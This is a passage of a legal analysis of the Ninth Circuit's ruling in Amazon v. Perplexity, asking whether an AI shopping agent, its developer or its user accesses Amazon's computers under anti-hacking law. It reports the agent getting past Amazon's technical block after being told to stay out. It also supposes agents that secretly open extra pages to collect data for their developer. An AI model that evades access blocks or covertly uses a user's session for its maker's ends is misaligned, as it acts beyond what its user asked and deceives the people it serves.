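The panel dealt with the CDAFA claim in two paragraphs. Amazon had argued that this California law defines access more broadly, has simpler requirements on permission, and doesn't require the defendant to have obtained any information. The panel answered that liability under the law still depends on who accesses a computer or causes the access, and that this was the user. McCarthy, who welcomes the ruling, treats this step as settling the claim.

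The state claim deserved more discussion. California's definition of access includes causing input to a computer's functions, so the panel needed more than its point that Perplexity never gained entry to Amazon's servers to reject the claim. It also needed to explain why Perplexity doesn't cause the access or the input. Instead, it concluded that the user accesses Amazon, which doesn't settle the question because one party can access a computer while another causes the access.

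Events also usually have more than one cause. The user's request causes the Assistant to search Amazon, but so does the instruction from Perplexity's servers, in the ordinary sense of "cause". The panel wrote that the Assistant relies on both.

Amazon might have lost anyway, because a court would have to limit what "causes" means. Otherwise, Apple would cause input to Amazon's servers whenever somebody shopped in Safari. The court might require that the defendant chose the particular action, which would help Amazon, or that it acted for its own ends, which would help Perplexity.

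Amazon would also have had to prove a lack of permission. Wu cites *Oracle v. Rimini Street*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that taking data by a method the website's terms prohibit does not violate the CDAFA if the taking itself is generally permitted. The panel cited no California decision on what "causing" access means, so this part of the ruling looks the most likely to be rejected if a California appeals court takes up the question.

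### Harm, hardship and the public interest

Chesney and the panel also disagreed about the other requirements for an injunction, largely because they disagreed about whether Perplexity was probably breaking the law.

According to PPC Land, Chesney found irreparable harm mainly because Perplexity had made clear that it would not stop. Earlier decisions in her district had treated continued unauthorized access after a demand to stop as irreparable harm in itself. On the balance of hardships, she noted that Comet could still operate elsewhere and relied on a precedent that harm from having to stop illegal conduct deserves little protection. On the public interest, she sided with Amazon, giving more weight to protecting computers from unauthorized access than to Perplexity's arguments about consumer choice and innovation.

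Each of these findings assumes a probable violation. McCarthy (2026), in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service*, complains that such reasoning turns the CFAA into "one giant circle of enforcing platform preferences". In his view, the reasoning is circular because Amazon's ban makes the agent's access unauthorized, which then puts the public interest on Amazon's side. He grants that platforms have real interests in preventing fraud and in knowing when automated systems are operating in customers' accounts. Perplexity argued on appeal that Chesney had treated separate legal tests as one.

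The panel partly defended the district judge, writing that she had discussed every requirement, even though much of her analysis presupposed a CFAA violation. Once the panel rejected that premise, it called irreparable harm "a closer question". It contrasted Amazon's fears of a worse shopping experience with an earlier case in which US Customs had detained goods that a seller had already promised to new customers with large orders. The damage to that seller's reputation was obvious because the customers would not have received what they ordered. Amazon's security evidence was also weak. Only one of the risks in its expert's declaration involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon.

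On hardships and the public interest, though, the panel reasoned much as Chesney had, but from the opposite premise, that Perplexity's conduct was probably lawful. It cited no evidence for its remark that an injunction would harm consumer choice and the development of the technology. If later evidence showed that Perplexity does access Amazon's computers, these two findings would lose most of their support, but Amazon's evidence of harm would still be weak.

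The panel also mentioned the Ninth Circuit's more flexible test. Under it, a plaintiff who raises only "serious questions" about the merits can still get an injunction if the balance of hardships tips sharply in its favor and it meets the other two requirements. A dispute with almost no precedent seems likely to raise serious questions, but the panel never discussed whether Amazon had raised any. It wrote only that the other factors did not "strongly favor" an injunction. Given the evidence of harm, Amazon would probably have failed this test too.

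### The limits the court set

The panel limited its holding to one word, one product and one website, and left tort claims open. It also wrote that the opinion applies to technology "only as presented in the filings in this case". It expects the legal understanding of AI agents to change as they become more sophisticated.

The panel's statement about screenshots and instructions includes the words "by themselves", which leaves open whether, on different evidence, Perplexity might control the Assistant in such a way that Perplexity itself enters Amazon's servers. The panel did not say how much control that would take. Goldman calls this an "undefined and currently invisible line" and expects inconsistent rulings and high legal costs as courts look for it.

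The panel also noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate agents' access through the terms of service its customers accept. The panel did not decide whether a particular term would be enforceable, or what Amazon could recover from a customer who broke it.

Because of these limits, a later court could fairly easily reach a different result for an agent that works differently from Comet. The reading of "whoever" will be harder to avoid, because it doesn't depend on how any particular agent works. Under that reading, software can't be the one who accesses a computer under the CFAA, though Smith wrote only that the statute's plain language "suggests" this.

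## Can a website withdraw the permission that a user has given?

On the record it had, the panel decided who accesses Amazon's computers, but it did not address authorization. Judge Chesney had decided that question in Amazon's favor in March. Her conclusion no longer supports an injunction, but no higher court has rejected it, and it will matter again if fuller evidence shows that Perplexity does access Amazon's computers.

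### Two permissions

A customer who uses the Assistant to shop on Amazon has agreed to let it work in her account. Amazon had not agreed, and had repeatedly told Perplexity so. Chesney treated the customer's permission and Amazon's as separate and concluded that Perplexity probably needed both. According to PPC Land, she also found that the Assistant sends private account information to Perplexity's servers to carry out the customer's request. That finding satisfied another element of the CFAA claim, obtaining information.

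Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and confine them to the public parts of the site, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains. So even an agent that identified itself would have had no permission under those terms to enter a customer's account. But in the Ninth Circuit, breaking a website's terms isn't enough for liability under the CFAA. Amazon's direct demands to Perplexity therefore mattered more, and Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision, for their legal effect. No court had applied that decision to AI agents before, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

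To reach the required $5,000 of loss, Chesney counted the staff time Amazon had spent keeping Comet out. Perplexity objected that the Supreme Court, in *Van Buren*, had tied "loss" to technological harms, such as corrupted files. The cost of building a block isn't obviously a harm of that kind. McCarthy complains that Chesney acknowledged the difficulty and then resolved it in Amazon's favor without saying why.

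The statute gives her some support because it defines loss to include the reasonable cost of "responding to an offense", but that only helps if there was an offense. If Comet's visits were lawful, the money Amazon spent on stopping them looks more like an ordinary business expense. McCarthy wants courts to require technological harm, since that would separate real intrusions from useful services that a website merely dislikes. He says a few courts have agreed but many have not. He thinks the argument is even weaker for the state claim, because California courts have long counted the cost of investigating and responding as a loss.

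### Facebook v. Power Ventures

Power Ventures ran Power.com, a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. Its users gave it access to their Facebook accounts. In December 2008 it began a promotion, offering $100 to each of the first 100 people who brought in 100 friends. When a user clicked a button marked "Yes, I do!", Power created an event, photo or status on her Facebook profile, and in many cases messages then went out to her friends. Facebook's system sent outside addresses more than 60,000 e-mails promoting Power.

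Facebook noticed on December 1 and sent a cease-and-desist letter the same day. It tried to get Power to join its program for outside developers and blocked Power's IP address, the number that identifies a computer on the internet. Power switched to other addresses and continued until late January 2009. The trial court awarded Facebook just over $3 million in statutory damages, along with other relief, and held Power's founder, Steven Vachani, personally liable.

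The Ninth Circuit narrowed this in its amended opinion in *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), which lawyers usually cite under Power's name. It held that Power had implied permission until the letter arrived, and violated the CFAA and the California statute only by continuing after that. The judges threw out the damages award and told the trial court to reconsider remedies.

The court drew two rules from its earlier cases. First, a person lacks authorization if she never had permission to use a computer or if the owner has explicitly revoked that permission, and "technological gamesmanship" after that does not excuse liability. Second, violating a website's terms of use does not by itself create liability. The court therefore held that Power needed permission both from its users, who controlled their own pages, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers.

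The judges compared Power to someone who wants to borrow a friend's jewelry from a safe deposit box. The friend has agreed, but the borrower arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun, and the bank throws him out. He now needs the bank's permission to come back, whatever the friend says. Seyfarth Shaw's *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc* (2016), a law firm's commentary from the month of the original opinion, says that the analogy lacks nuance. The analogy is persuasive largely because the shotgun gives the bank an obvious reason to exclude the borrower, but the court's rule doesn't require the computer's owner to have any particular reason.

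Power asked the court to reconsider. Its lawyers, Anderson, Hofmann and Kerr (2016), argued in *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* that the decision contradicted *United States v. Nosal*, a 2012 ruling by a larger bench of the same court. In *Nosal*, the judges had refused to treat violations of written computer-use policies as crimes under the CFAA. One of their examples was a person who lets a friend or relative into her Facebook account, which Facebook's terms forbade. Power's lawyers saw no reason why the same act should become a crime once Facebook had put its terms in a letter. They said the letter mostly listed terms of use that Power had broken.

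They also argued that people delegate access to their accounts all the time, as when an employee asks a coworker to check her e-mail for a document, or somebody uses a program to move messages from one account to another. They wrote that the ruling makes all of this criminal as soon as the computer's owner objects, and probably makes the account holder an accomplice. The Ninth Circuit amended its opinion in December 2016 but refused to rehear the case, and no judge asked for a vote on rehearing it. The Supreme Court later declined to hear the case.

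The similar facts explain why Amazon wanted this precedent. Facebook and Amazon each wrote to the company it saw as an intruder and put up a technical block, and each says the other side got around it. Their cases also share a weak point, since both companies' notices restated the site's terms. In the letter it sent before suing, Amazon (2025) says it had told Perplexity that agents must act openly "in accordance with Amazon's Conditions of Use". If a letter restating the terms was enough to revoke Power's permission, Amazon's probably was too.

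The two services are less alike. McCarthy points out that Power was building a competing social network, copied Facebook users' information into it and used their friendships to advertise itself. A Comet user is still shopping at Amazon and has handed part of the work to software. McCarthy faults Chesney for not discussing this difference, or whether an AI agent is more like a browser or a human assistant who has been lent a password. But the 2016 court didn't say that its rule depended on Power being a rival or a nuisance. Chesney's order contains little analysis, but on authorization a binding precedent fairly clearly favored Amazon.

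### How the panel set the precedent aside

*Power Ventures* bound the three appeals judges too, but they could decide that it had answered a different question. They wrote that the 2016 court "assumed without discussion" that Power had accessed Facebook's computers, and spent most of its analysis on authorization (quoted in Wu). Courts don't usually treat a point that nobody argued as settled, so the panel was free to ask whether Perplexity accesses Amazon's computers at all. It decided that Perplexity does not, so it didn't need to decide whether Amazon's refusal counted.

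The facts support this distinction. Facebook tried to keep Power out by blocking Power's IP address, which makes sense only if the requests were coming from Power's computers. Nobody therefore had reason to argue about whether Power had accessed Facebook. Amazon couldn't have blocked Comet the same way, because Comet's requests come from the IP addresses of Amazon's own customers.

Another part of the 2016 opinion shows how the court might have reasoned if somebody had raised the issue. Facebook had also sued under a federal law on deceptive commercial e-mail, and for that claim the judges had to decide who had "initiated" the messages. They found that Power, its users and Facebook all had. That law expressly allows for several people to initiate one message. The CFAA has no such provision about access, but it also has no provision that only one person can access a computer at a time.

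*Power Ventures* is still good law in the Ninth Circuit. McCarthy, who calls that decision "infamous", notes that the Perplexity ruling was not the outright revocation some people had hoped for. A developer whose own computers enter customers' accounts would still have to consider *Power Ventures*.

The panel compared the Assistant with a browser extension made by BrandTotal, an advertising consultancy. People installed the extension in their own browsers, where it collected data that Meta's servers had already sent to them. With the extension, then, the user accessed the servers, and Meta's permission was in dispute. According to an order in the case from the Northern District of California, Meta's terms forbid anyone to collect data by automated means without its consent, and its defenses include closing accounts and using tests to tell people from programs. Ropes & Gray reports that the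 trial court held in 2022 that such passive collection did not amount to accessing Meta's servers.

The panel recognized that the Assistant does more than this, but thought it mattered more that in both cases the developer's servers didn't communicate directly with the website's. BrandTotal is fairly weak support for anything broader. A magistrate judge decided it, so it doesn't bind the appeals court, and the ruling is hard to summarize. *Can Facebook Stop Data Snarfers*, on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the 68-page opinion "overwhelming, complicated, and confusing" and reaches no firm conclusion about when Facebook can shut such collectors down.

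### Gates up or down

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court set the current test for authorization. Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, was entitled to look up license plates in a police database. Prosecutors charged him under the CFAA after he ran a search for money, which his department's policy forbade.

Van Buren accessed the database himself, with his own login, and the dispute was about how far his department's permission extended. The Court held that he had not exceeded it. It described authorization as gates that are either up or down, both at the entrance to a computer system and at areas inside it. If a gate is up, a person may go in for any reason. The department's policy limited the purpose of Van Buren's searches but left the gate to the database up. The Court warned that the opposite reading of the statute would criminalize a "breathtaking amount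 of commonplace computer activity."

In *Van Buren*, the sergeant used the database himself, and nobody had told him to stay out of it. A Comet user resembles him in one respect, since she has a valid login to the part of the system she enters, but Perplexity has no login of its own.

In a footnote, the Court also declined to say whether only technological limits can lower a gate or whether a contract or written policy can too. If only technological limits count, Amazon's letters and terms of service are irrelevant to authorization, and its case on that issue depends on its technical block.

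### Public pages and forbidden methods

The Ninth Circuit applied the gates test to the open web in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ, a data-analytics company, used its own automated software to copy profiles that LinkedIn members had made public. LinkedIn sent a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block hiQ. hiQ itself accessed the site, and the permission in dispute was LinkedIn's.

The court sided with hiQ because anybody could view the profiles without a password, so viewing them required no permission that LinkedIn could withdraw. However, the court was upholding a preliminary injunction and found only that hiQ had raised serious questions on the point. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with the companies agreeing to a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban, as Ropes & Gray recount.

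*hiQ* would help an AI agent that compares prices on Amazon's public product pages, but it doesn't directly help one inside an account, where the customer had to sign in. It does show that a website can refuse access and block bots without making its public pages legally off limits. LinkedIn's systems were blocking roughly 95 million automated attempts a day, according to a passage of the opinion that Wu cites, and the court still treated the public profiles as open. Together, *Power Ventures* and *hiQ* suggest that a website's cease-and-desist letter has effect under the CFAA only when the pages it covers require a login.

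Perplexity's best precedent on forbidden software is probably *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018). Oracle sells business software, and Rimini Street was a contractor that maintained it for some of Oracle's customers. Those customers were allowed to download support materials from Oracle's website, and Rimini did so on their behalf, using automated tools that Oracle's terms of use prohibited. The Ninth Circuit held that Oracle's ban on the method didn't undo a permission that otherwise existed, and rejected Oracle's claim under California's CDAFA. It distinguished *Power Ventures* because Rimini was allowed to take the material in the first place.

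A Comet user is in much the same position as Oracle's customers. She is allowed to buy a coffee grinder through her own account, but Amazon objects to her automating the purchase. The Assistant's case may be a little easier because it works in the customer's browser, whereas Rimini was a separate company that did the downloading itself.

Amazon can answer that its objection goes further than Oracle's did. Its terms prohibit agents from entering customer accounts at all, and it specifically told Perplexity to stay out. That could be described as a ban on either a method or a visitor. The Oracle decision also concerned state anti-hacking law, so it doesn't directly control the federal claim.

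### Is a block on software a closed gate?

After Amazon blocked the Assistant in August 2025, customers could still use their passwords to log in to their accounts in Chrome, or in Comet with the Assistant switched off. The open question is whether such a block lowers a gate, in the sense of *Van Buren*, or only enforces a rule about which tools customers may use.

Amazon can make a respectable case that its block lowers a gate. The block was code, so it counts as a technological limit even on the narrowest reading of the Supreme Court's footnote. Facebook's block on Power wasn't aimed at passwords either. In its brief asking the Supreme Court to leave the Power decision alone, Facebook (2017) said that Power had ignored an instruction to "keep out" and then got around "digital fences". Amazon could say almost the same about Perplexity. If websites had to admit a developer whenever any customer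 invited it, they could exclude a company they distrusted only by closing the accounts of customers who had done nothing else wrong.

Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, sees merit in this. He writes that Amazon had stated clearly what it wanted, and that it is fair to ask why the law shouldn't support it. He thinks server operators need that kind of power against hostile attacks, but that they will also claim more of it than they should have.

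Wu takes the opposite view. He argues that Amazon blocked the software a signed-in customer was using but left her credentials valid, so her gate stayed up. He calls such a restriction "a terms-of-service limit dressed in code". The police department in *Van Buren* could not make it a federal crime to break its rule about purposes, and Wu thinks a website should not be able to do so with a rule about tools merely by enforcing it automatically. On this view, Perplexity's evasion of the block does not affect the outcome, because it only let customers finish tasks they were entitled to do.

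He draws on Orin Kerr, a law professor whose 2016 article on computer trespass argues that granting somebody an account "confers rights on the account holder and her agents." An agent's rights are narrower than the account holder's and extend only to acting for her. Kerr isn't a neutral authority on *Power Ventures*, since he was one of the lawyers who signed Power's petition. The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument, though it may be better than the court thought.

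Wu also relies too heavily on the Supreme Court's footnote. He writes that the Court expressly left open whether limits unconnected with credentials count as gates at all. The Court left open whether limits in contracts and policies count alongside technological ones, and a block written in code is most naturally a technological limit. Wu concedes in a note that his argument rests on how the Court characterized the statute, and that the Court made no holding about restrictions on particular software.

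Wu objects that whether a purchase is a federal crime shouldn't depend on whether the website has objected to the tool, which he says no party can see at the moment of access. This worry about fair notice is stronger for customers than for Perplexity, because most shoppers can't see whether a website has objected, while Perplexity had been told several times that Amazon did.

The best reason to side with Wu is probably that software blocks are common and browsers routinely use an established browser's name to get past them. If every check on a visitor's software counted as a gate, a person who changed her browser's user-agent string to reach her own bank account could be committing a federal offense. A court could avoid that result by also requiring an explicit, personal refusal, as *Power Ventures* did, but liability would then depend mostly on the refusal rather than the code.

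The answer may also depend on whose permission is at issue. If Perplexity is the one entering the website, *Power Ventures* fits closely. Under that case, a company that has been told to stay out can't rely on its customers' consent, and a Ninth Circuit panel would need a good reason to hold otherwise. But the panel's reading of "access" treats the customer as the one entering, which makes Amazon's position much weaker. Amazon sent its letters to Perplexity, while the customer has a working password and has at most broken a term of service, which by itself is not enough to violate the CFAA.

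Amazon's terms allow it to close the account of a customer who uses an AI agent in violation of them. Closing the account would clearly withdraw the customer's access, rather than restrict which tools the customer may use. According to Wu, nothing in the record suggests that Amazon has done this to anyone who used the Assistant. Facebook also left its users' accounts open while it sued Power.

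## When would a developer count as the one who accesses the site?

The panel held that Perplexity does not enter Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. It did not decide whether, "on a different record or new facts," Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that gives Perplexity itself entry. So a developer could still count as the one who accesses a website, but the opinion gives no example.

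### "Order paper towels"

Amazon argues that Perplexity already has that kind of control. In the paper-towels example from Amazon's petition for rehearing, the customer names no store, but Amazon wrote that the Assistant will enter Amazon's store "regardless, acting under Perplexity's control," MediaPost reports.

The example does real damage to the panel's statement that the user accesses Amazon, because the CFAA covers only intentional access.

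It casts less doubt on the panel's conclusion that Perplexity does not access Amazon. Perplexity's servers receive the same kind of screenshots and send the same kind of instructions whether or not the customer names a store, and they don't contact Amazon in either case. Amazon has to prove that Perplexity accessed its site, and showing that the customer didn't intend to access it is not enough. It's possible that nobody intentionally accessed Amazon in the sense the CFAA requires. That would be an odd result, but criminal statutes have gaps, and under the rule of lenity courts are not supposed to stretch the wording to fill them.

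Many judges would probably resist that result and look for somebody who did decide to enter, most obviously the company whose model picked the store. So the panel's reasoning still holds in this example, but only by relying heavily on its two sentences about screenshots and instructions.

Perplexity's best reply is that the customer also makes a choice when she lets the Assistant pick the store. In agency law, a person who accepts an errand may do what is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", a phrase Wu quotes from a standard summary of that law. Picking a store is an ordinary part of buying paper towels. The customer's earlier sign-in to Amazon also gives her some reason to expect the Assistant to shop there. The reply is weaker if she signed in months ago and forgot, or if she would have refused to buy from Amazon if asked.

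The example also can't support the injunction that Amazon wanted reinstated. Judge Chesney's order would have kept the Assistant out of customers' accounts even if they had told it to go to Amazon. At most, the paper towel example would justify an order that the Assistant stay out unless the customer names the store. Perplexity could comply by having the Assistant first ask the customer which store to use.

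The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported Amazon. According to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), the association argued that the panel had failed to credit facts in the record that established Perplexity's control. It also complained of "profound uncertainty" about when a company is responsible for what its agent does. The uncertainty is real, but the ruling is narrower than the association suggests because the panel left other kinds of liability open.

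### What more control could mean

The panel knew that Perplexity had built the Assistant and that Perplexity's servers send it instructions for navigating Amazon's site. Something more would be needed for a developer to count as the one who accesses the site.

Perplexity might count as the one accessing Amazon if it sent the browser there without a request from the user, or if it overrode a request, for instance by buying from a store that pays Perplexity when the user named a different one. Evidence of either would suggest that Perplexity was using the user's browser for its own purposes. Perplexity might also count if it kept the user's login on its own servers and contacted Amazon from there, because it would lose the fact that helped it most.

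ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) predicts that courts will ask how much autonomy the agent has and how much control the developer exercises over its specific dealings with the website. Greater autonomy may not come with greater developer control, because an agent that plans a long task by itself leaves fewer decisions to both the user and the developer's staff. For example, when Perplexity's agent chooses a coffee grinder for a user, no Perplexity employee makes that choice.

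Under Amazon's argument, Perplexity controls what the agent does autonomously, because the model that makes the choices runs on Perplexity's servers. This is reasonable, since Perplexity chose the model, runs it and can change it. But the argument depends on where the model runs, just as the panel's conclusion depends on where the requests come from.

### Handing over the key

At the June hearing, the judges did not seem inclined to rule for Perplexity. They pushed back on its comparison of Comet requests to Safari or Chrome searches, though they struggled with both sides' arguments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026). Judge Tung offered his comparison to a user who gives Perplexity a key as one way to frame the case, not as his conclusion, according to Brittain's *US appeals court tests limits of 1986 computer fraud law*.

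The comparison to handing over a key fits Comet poorly, because the customer keeps the cookie, but it fits a cloud-run agent much better. OpenAI introduced one, ChatGPT agent, in July 2025, and said in a passage Wu quotes that ChatGPT carries out tasks "using its own virtual computer", which is a simulated machine that runs on a company's servers. If a customer signs in to a store through a browser on that machine, the machine holds the store's cookie and sends every request to the store.

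A website would have a stronger case against such an agent than Amazon had against Comet, because the developer couldn't argue that its computers never communicate with the website's. The Ninth Circuit's 2016 decision in *Power Ventures* would also help the website. The panel acknowledged that the decision's description of the facts "implied that Power accessed Facebook's servers", even though Facebook users had agreed to what Power did. That implication isn't a holding, but it suggests how Ninth Circuit judges might describe a company whose own computers enter customers' accounts.

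But the website wouldn't win automatically. The panel relied on the lack of direct communication to conclude that Perplexity had not entered, but it didn't say that direct communication always counts as entry, and there are good reasons not to. A virtual private network, or VPN, forwards its customers' web traffic through its own computers, so websites receive requests from the VPN company. Few people would say that this company accesses its customers' bank accounts.

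Wu writes that AI agents are increasingly moving to developers' servers. If he is right, courts may soon have to decide the question the panel avoided.

### Five cases under three tests

There are three tests for deciding who accesses a website. The panel relied mainly on where the request comes from. Amazon's argument depends on who makes the decisions. Wu proposes asking whose errand the agent is running, meaning whose purposes the visit serves. The table applies each test to five cases, from an ordinary browser feature to an agent that gathers data for its developer. "User" or "developer" indicates who accesses the website under that test.

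| Case | What the opinion implies | Where the request comes from | Who decides | Whose errand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A browser fills in a saved address | User | User | User | User |
| A local agent shops on Amazon because the user told it to | User, as the panel held for Comet | User | Disputed: the user picks the store, the developer's model picks the steps | User |
| A local agent picks Amazon itself | Probably the user | User | Developer | User |
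| A cloud-run agent signs in from the developer's computer | Open | Developer | Depends on what the user asked for | User |
| A local agent opens extra pages to collect data for its developer | Open, with a good argument for the developer | User | Developer | Developer |

Under every test, a developer clearly doesn't access a site just because its browser autofills a form there. Even Amazon distinguished the Assistant from an ordinary browser, so it evidently doesn't think that Apple enters its store whenever Safari fills in an address.

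One of two ways an agent can collect data is by keeping copies of the pages it had to open for the user's task anyway. Meta's case against BrandTotal suggests that this isn't access by the developer. BrandTotal wanted the data for its own business, but its browser extension made no visits to Facebook beyond the user's own.

Suppose a customer asks for a coffee grinder, and the agent also opens her past orders and a few hundred other product pages so that its developer can study prices. The requests leave her computer with her cookie attached, but she didn't ask for these visits and doesn't know about them, so she can hardly have accessed those pages intentionally. The developer did intend the visits, like a hacker working through somebody else's laptop. This is probably the clearest example of the control that the panel left for a later case.

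Nobody seems to have shown that Perplexity does this. Wu concludes that Perplexity was still carrying out the user's task, based on Judge Chesney's finding about why it received account information.

### Where the request comes from

The great advantage of the panel's test is that a court can apply it with evidence that engineers on both sides are likely to accept, as they did here. But it gives the wrong answer for the agent that opens extra pages and a doubtful one for the VPN.

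Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, cites two older cases that complicate the question further. One is *Cablevision*, a copyright case in which the customers counted as making the copies, even though the company supplied the machines. If a court reasoned the same way about access, the user of a cloud-run agent would be the one who accesses the site, even though the requests come from the developer's computers. But copyright law and anti-hacking law have different purposes, and no rule requires judges to treat copying and access alike.

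The other case is *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 dispute over software for buying scarce tickets. Goldman says the facts are still unclear. As he understands them, RMG gave its software to ticket brokers, who operated it themselves, but RMG continued to help them, for example by routing their purchase requests through many of its associated internet addresses so that they were harder for Ticketmaster to block. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories.

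Goldman asks whether the Perplexity ruling would now leave Ticketmaster with claims only against the brokers, or whether RMG's defeat suggests that Amazon should win under other laws. The relayed requests distinguish the two cases, because RMG's addresses were, by Goldman's account, in contact with Ticketmaster, whereas Perplexity's servers are never in contact with Amazon. A court applying the panel's test could therefore find that RMG accessed Ticketmaster's site but that Comet's user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's. Still, RMG's defeat is weak evidence of what "accesses" means in the CFAA, since a toolmaker can lose under several laws without being the one who accesses a computer under that statute.

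The panel's test also gives developers a reason to route their agents' requests through customers' computers. Suppose a company runs a shopping agent on its own servers and worries that it would count as the one who accesses the stores' websites. It could install a small program on each customer's computer and send the requests through that, so that they come from the customer instead of the company. The same model would still make the same choices, the company would receive the same pages, and the customer might not notice any difference.

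The law firm Ropes & Gray advises developers that a different architecture might change the result.

The test could leave websites worse off by rewarding developers for choosing the arrangement that is harder to detect. Requests from a developer's own computers tend to come from a limited set of internet addresses, which a website can recognize and block, as Facebook tried to do with Power. Requests relayed through customers' computers come from the same addresses as everybody else's. A local agent does have advantages for the customer, who keeps the login on her own machine and can watch the agent work. A relay that only forwards requests would provide few of these advantages, and a judge who saw that a developer had added one only to change the route might well decide that the developer still controlled the visit.

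### Who makes the decisions

A developer can't get around Amazon's test by moving software from one computer to another. The test also produces the right result for the agent that opens extra pages.

Even a small purchase involves many decisions. The customer may choose the store and the product while the model chooses the seller, the delivery option and every click. The CFAA is about entering a computer, so the relevant decision is presumably the one to enter the site, not the choice of product. Under that test, Amazon would lose the case before the panel, in which the user directs the Assistant to Amazon.com.

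To win that case, Amazon has to count the smaller decisions too, and then the test covers a lot of ordinary software. For example, an e-mail program can check for new messages every few minutes, on a schedule its maker set and the user has never looked at. Few people would say the maker accesses the mail server each time.

Amazon's use of *Power Ventures* also makes it harder to exclude Safari. Amazon told the Ninth Circuit that its argument followed that decision, and that a "relatively ministerial, user-directed task", meaning a routine job that the user has asked for, can be ascribed to Perplexity. But if a company accesses a website when its software does routine jobs on request, autofill starts to look like access by Apple. Amazon needs it to matter who makes the decisions in order to exclude Safari, but its argument from *Power Ventures* doesn't seem to require the software to make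 any.

Developers could design around this test too. An agent could display a button that reads "Continue to Amazon?" before it enters the store. Many customers would click it without reading, as people do with cookie notices, but the developer could still say that the customer had decided.

### Whose errand it is

Wu wants courts to presume that when an agent is carrying out a task its user assigned, the developer has the same right to enter the website as the user. The website could rebut this presumption by identifying a particular visit that served the developer's own ends. Wu would count a visit as serving those ends if the developer used the session for more than the user's immediate command required.

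Wu takes this from the old rule on when an employer must pay for harm caused by an employee. In *Joel v. Morison*, an English case from 1834, the court held that an employer was liable for what an employee did on the employer's business, but not for what he did on "a frolic of his own." Wu applies the same distinction to a developer that starts using a customer's session for its own project.

The test produces sensible results in all five cases, and those results don't change when a developer moves its agent to a different computer. It could also explain why Power lost, because the messages sent to Facebook users' friends promoted Power's own website, although the 2016 court didn't give that reason.

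It is less convincing as an account of who *accesses* a website. If a woman sends a friend to the store for paper towels, the friend is the one who enters the store. The errand explains why the friend is there and perhaps why she is allowed in. Wu's own language suggests that the developer accesses the site, since he says it "inherits" the user's authorization, and a developer needs authorization only if it is accessing something. The rule about employers has the same limitation. It makes the employer liable for harm an employee causes on an errand, but it ordinarily doesn't excuse the employee.

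If Perplexity accesses Amazon by relying on its users' permission, the case depends on whether that access is authorized. Under *Power Ventures*, users' consent isn't enough after the website has refused, so Wu would have to persuade the Ninth Circuit to limit that decision. Perplexity avoided this problem because the panel held that it doesn't access Amazon at all.

A further problem is that a developer may have mixed motives. It may charge for a subscription or take a commission from stores, and also want to learn from what its agent sees. Suppose the Assistant orders the paper towels from a store that pays Perplexity a commission. The customer gets what she asked for, and Perplexity earns money from the choice of store. Wu cites OpenAI's published rules for its models, which forbid them to pursue goals such as "revenue or upsell for OpenAI", as evidence that agents are built to serve their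 users. Such a rule is welcome, but it covers the model's goals, and a company can still profit from a session in ways that the model has nothing to do with.

Judges in California have already faced this difficulty under the state's wiretapping law, which Wu offers as a parallel. Websites often hire outside companies to record their conversations with customers, and courts have to decide whether the outside company is an eavesdropper or just an extension of the website. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal judge treated the recording company as an extension because it didn't use the data for itself. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), another judge in the same district adopted a stricter "capability test", under which a company can count as an eavesdropper if it is able to use the data for its own purposes, even if it never does. Most developers whose servers receive a customer's screenshots would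 have trouble showing that they are just an extension of the customer under the stricter test.

A website would also find it hard to prove who an agent was acting for, since it never sees what the customer typed. Wu answers that the website can examine the requests that reach its servers and get the rest of the evidence through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence. That is true, but the website would have to sue before it could get the rest, and it would bear the burden of proof.

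Wu's question seems most useful as a check on the panel's test. A court could presume that whoever's computer sends the request is the one accessing the site, with an exception when a developer uses a customer's browser for visits she didn't ask for. That would not change the result for Comet, but the developer would count as the one accessing the site when its agent gathers data for it. The user would probably still count as the one accessing the site to buy paper towels, because she asked the agent to buy them somewhere. This rule would not settle the case of a cloud-run agent, whose developer sends the requests but does so entirely for the user. A court would then have to choose between something like *Cablevision*, in which the customer acts through the company's machines, and Judge Tung's picture of a company that enters with a borrowed key.

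### What better evidence could change

Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026) reports that Amazon's petition warned the panel's ruling might "occupy the field" in an area with little case law. There is some risk of that, since judges facing a new kind of case tend to rely on the one appellate opinion available. But Wilson Sonsini warns against reading too much into a decision that depended on how this particular tool works. A judge hearing a case about a cloud-run agent would have good grounds to distinguish it.

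The Ninth Circuit's refusal to rehear the case left the question of control open. Amazon can still argue it before Judge Chesney with evidence it didn't have in March. The most useful evidence would be records of what customers typed before the Assistant entered Amazon, and of how the model chose a store when customers didn't name one. If those records showed that Perplexity steered customers to particular stores for its own benefit, or opened pages that their requests didn't call for, Amazon would have a much better argument that Perplexity was the one accessing the site. If they showed customers asking for a coffee grinder from Amazon and getting one, Amazon's argument would be about as strong as it was in August.

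## What can the user be held responsible for?

Under the August ruling, a customer who sends the Assistant to buy a coffee grinder is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, just as if they had signed in and bought it by hand. Accessing a computer violates the CFAA only if the other elements are present, most importantly a lack of authorization. Whether the customer owes anybody money is a separate question that depends mostly on contract and negligence law.

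The headline of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), an article by the technology writer Mike Masnick, says that readers' AI agents can't violate hacking law but that readers themselves might. That is accurate, but readers could mistake it for a finding about users. The panel didn't consider whether any shopper had violated any law.

### A shopper's risk under the CFAA

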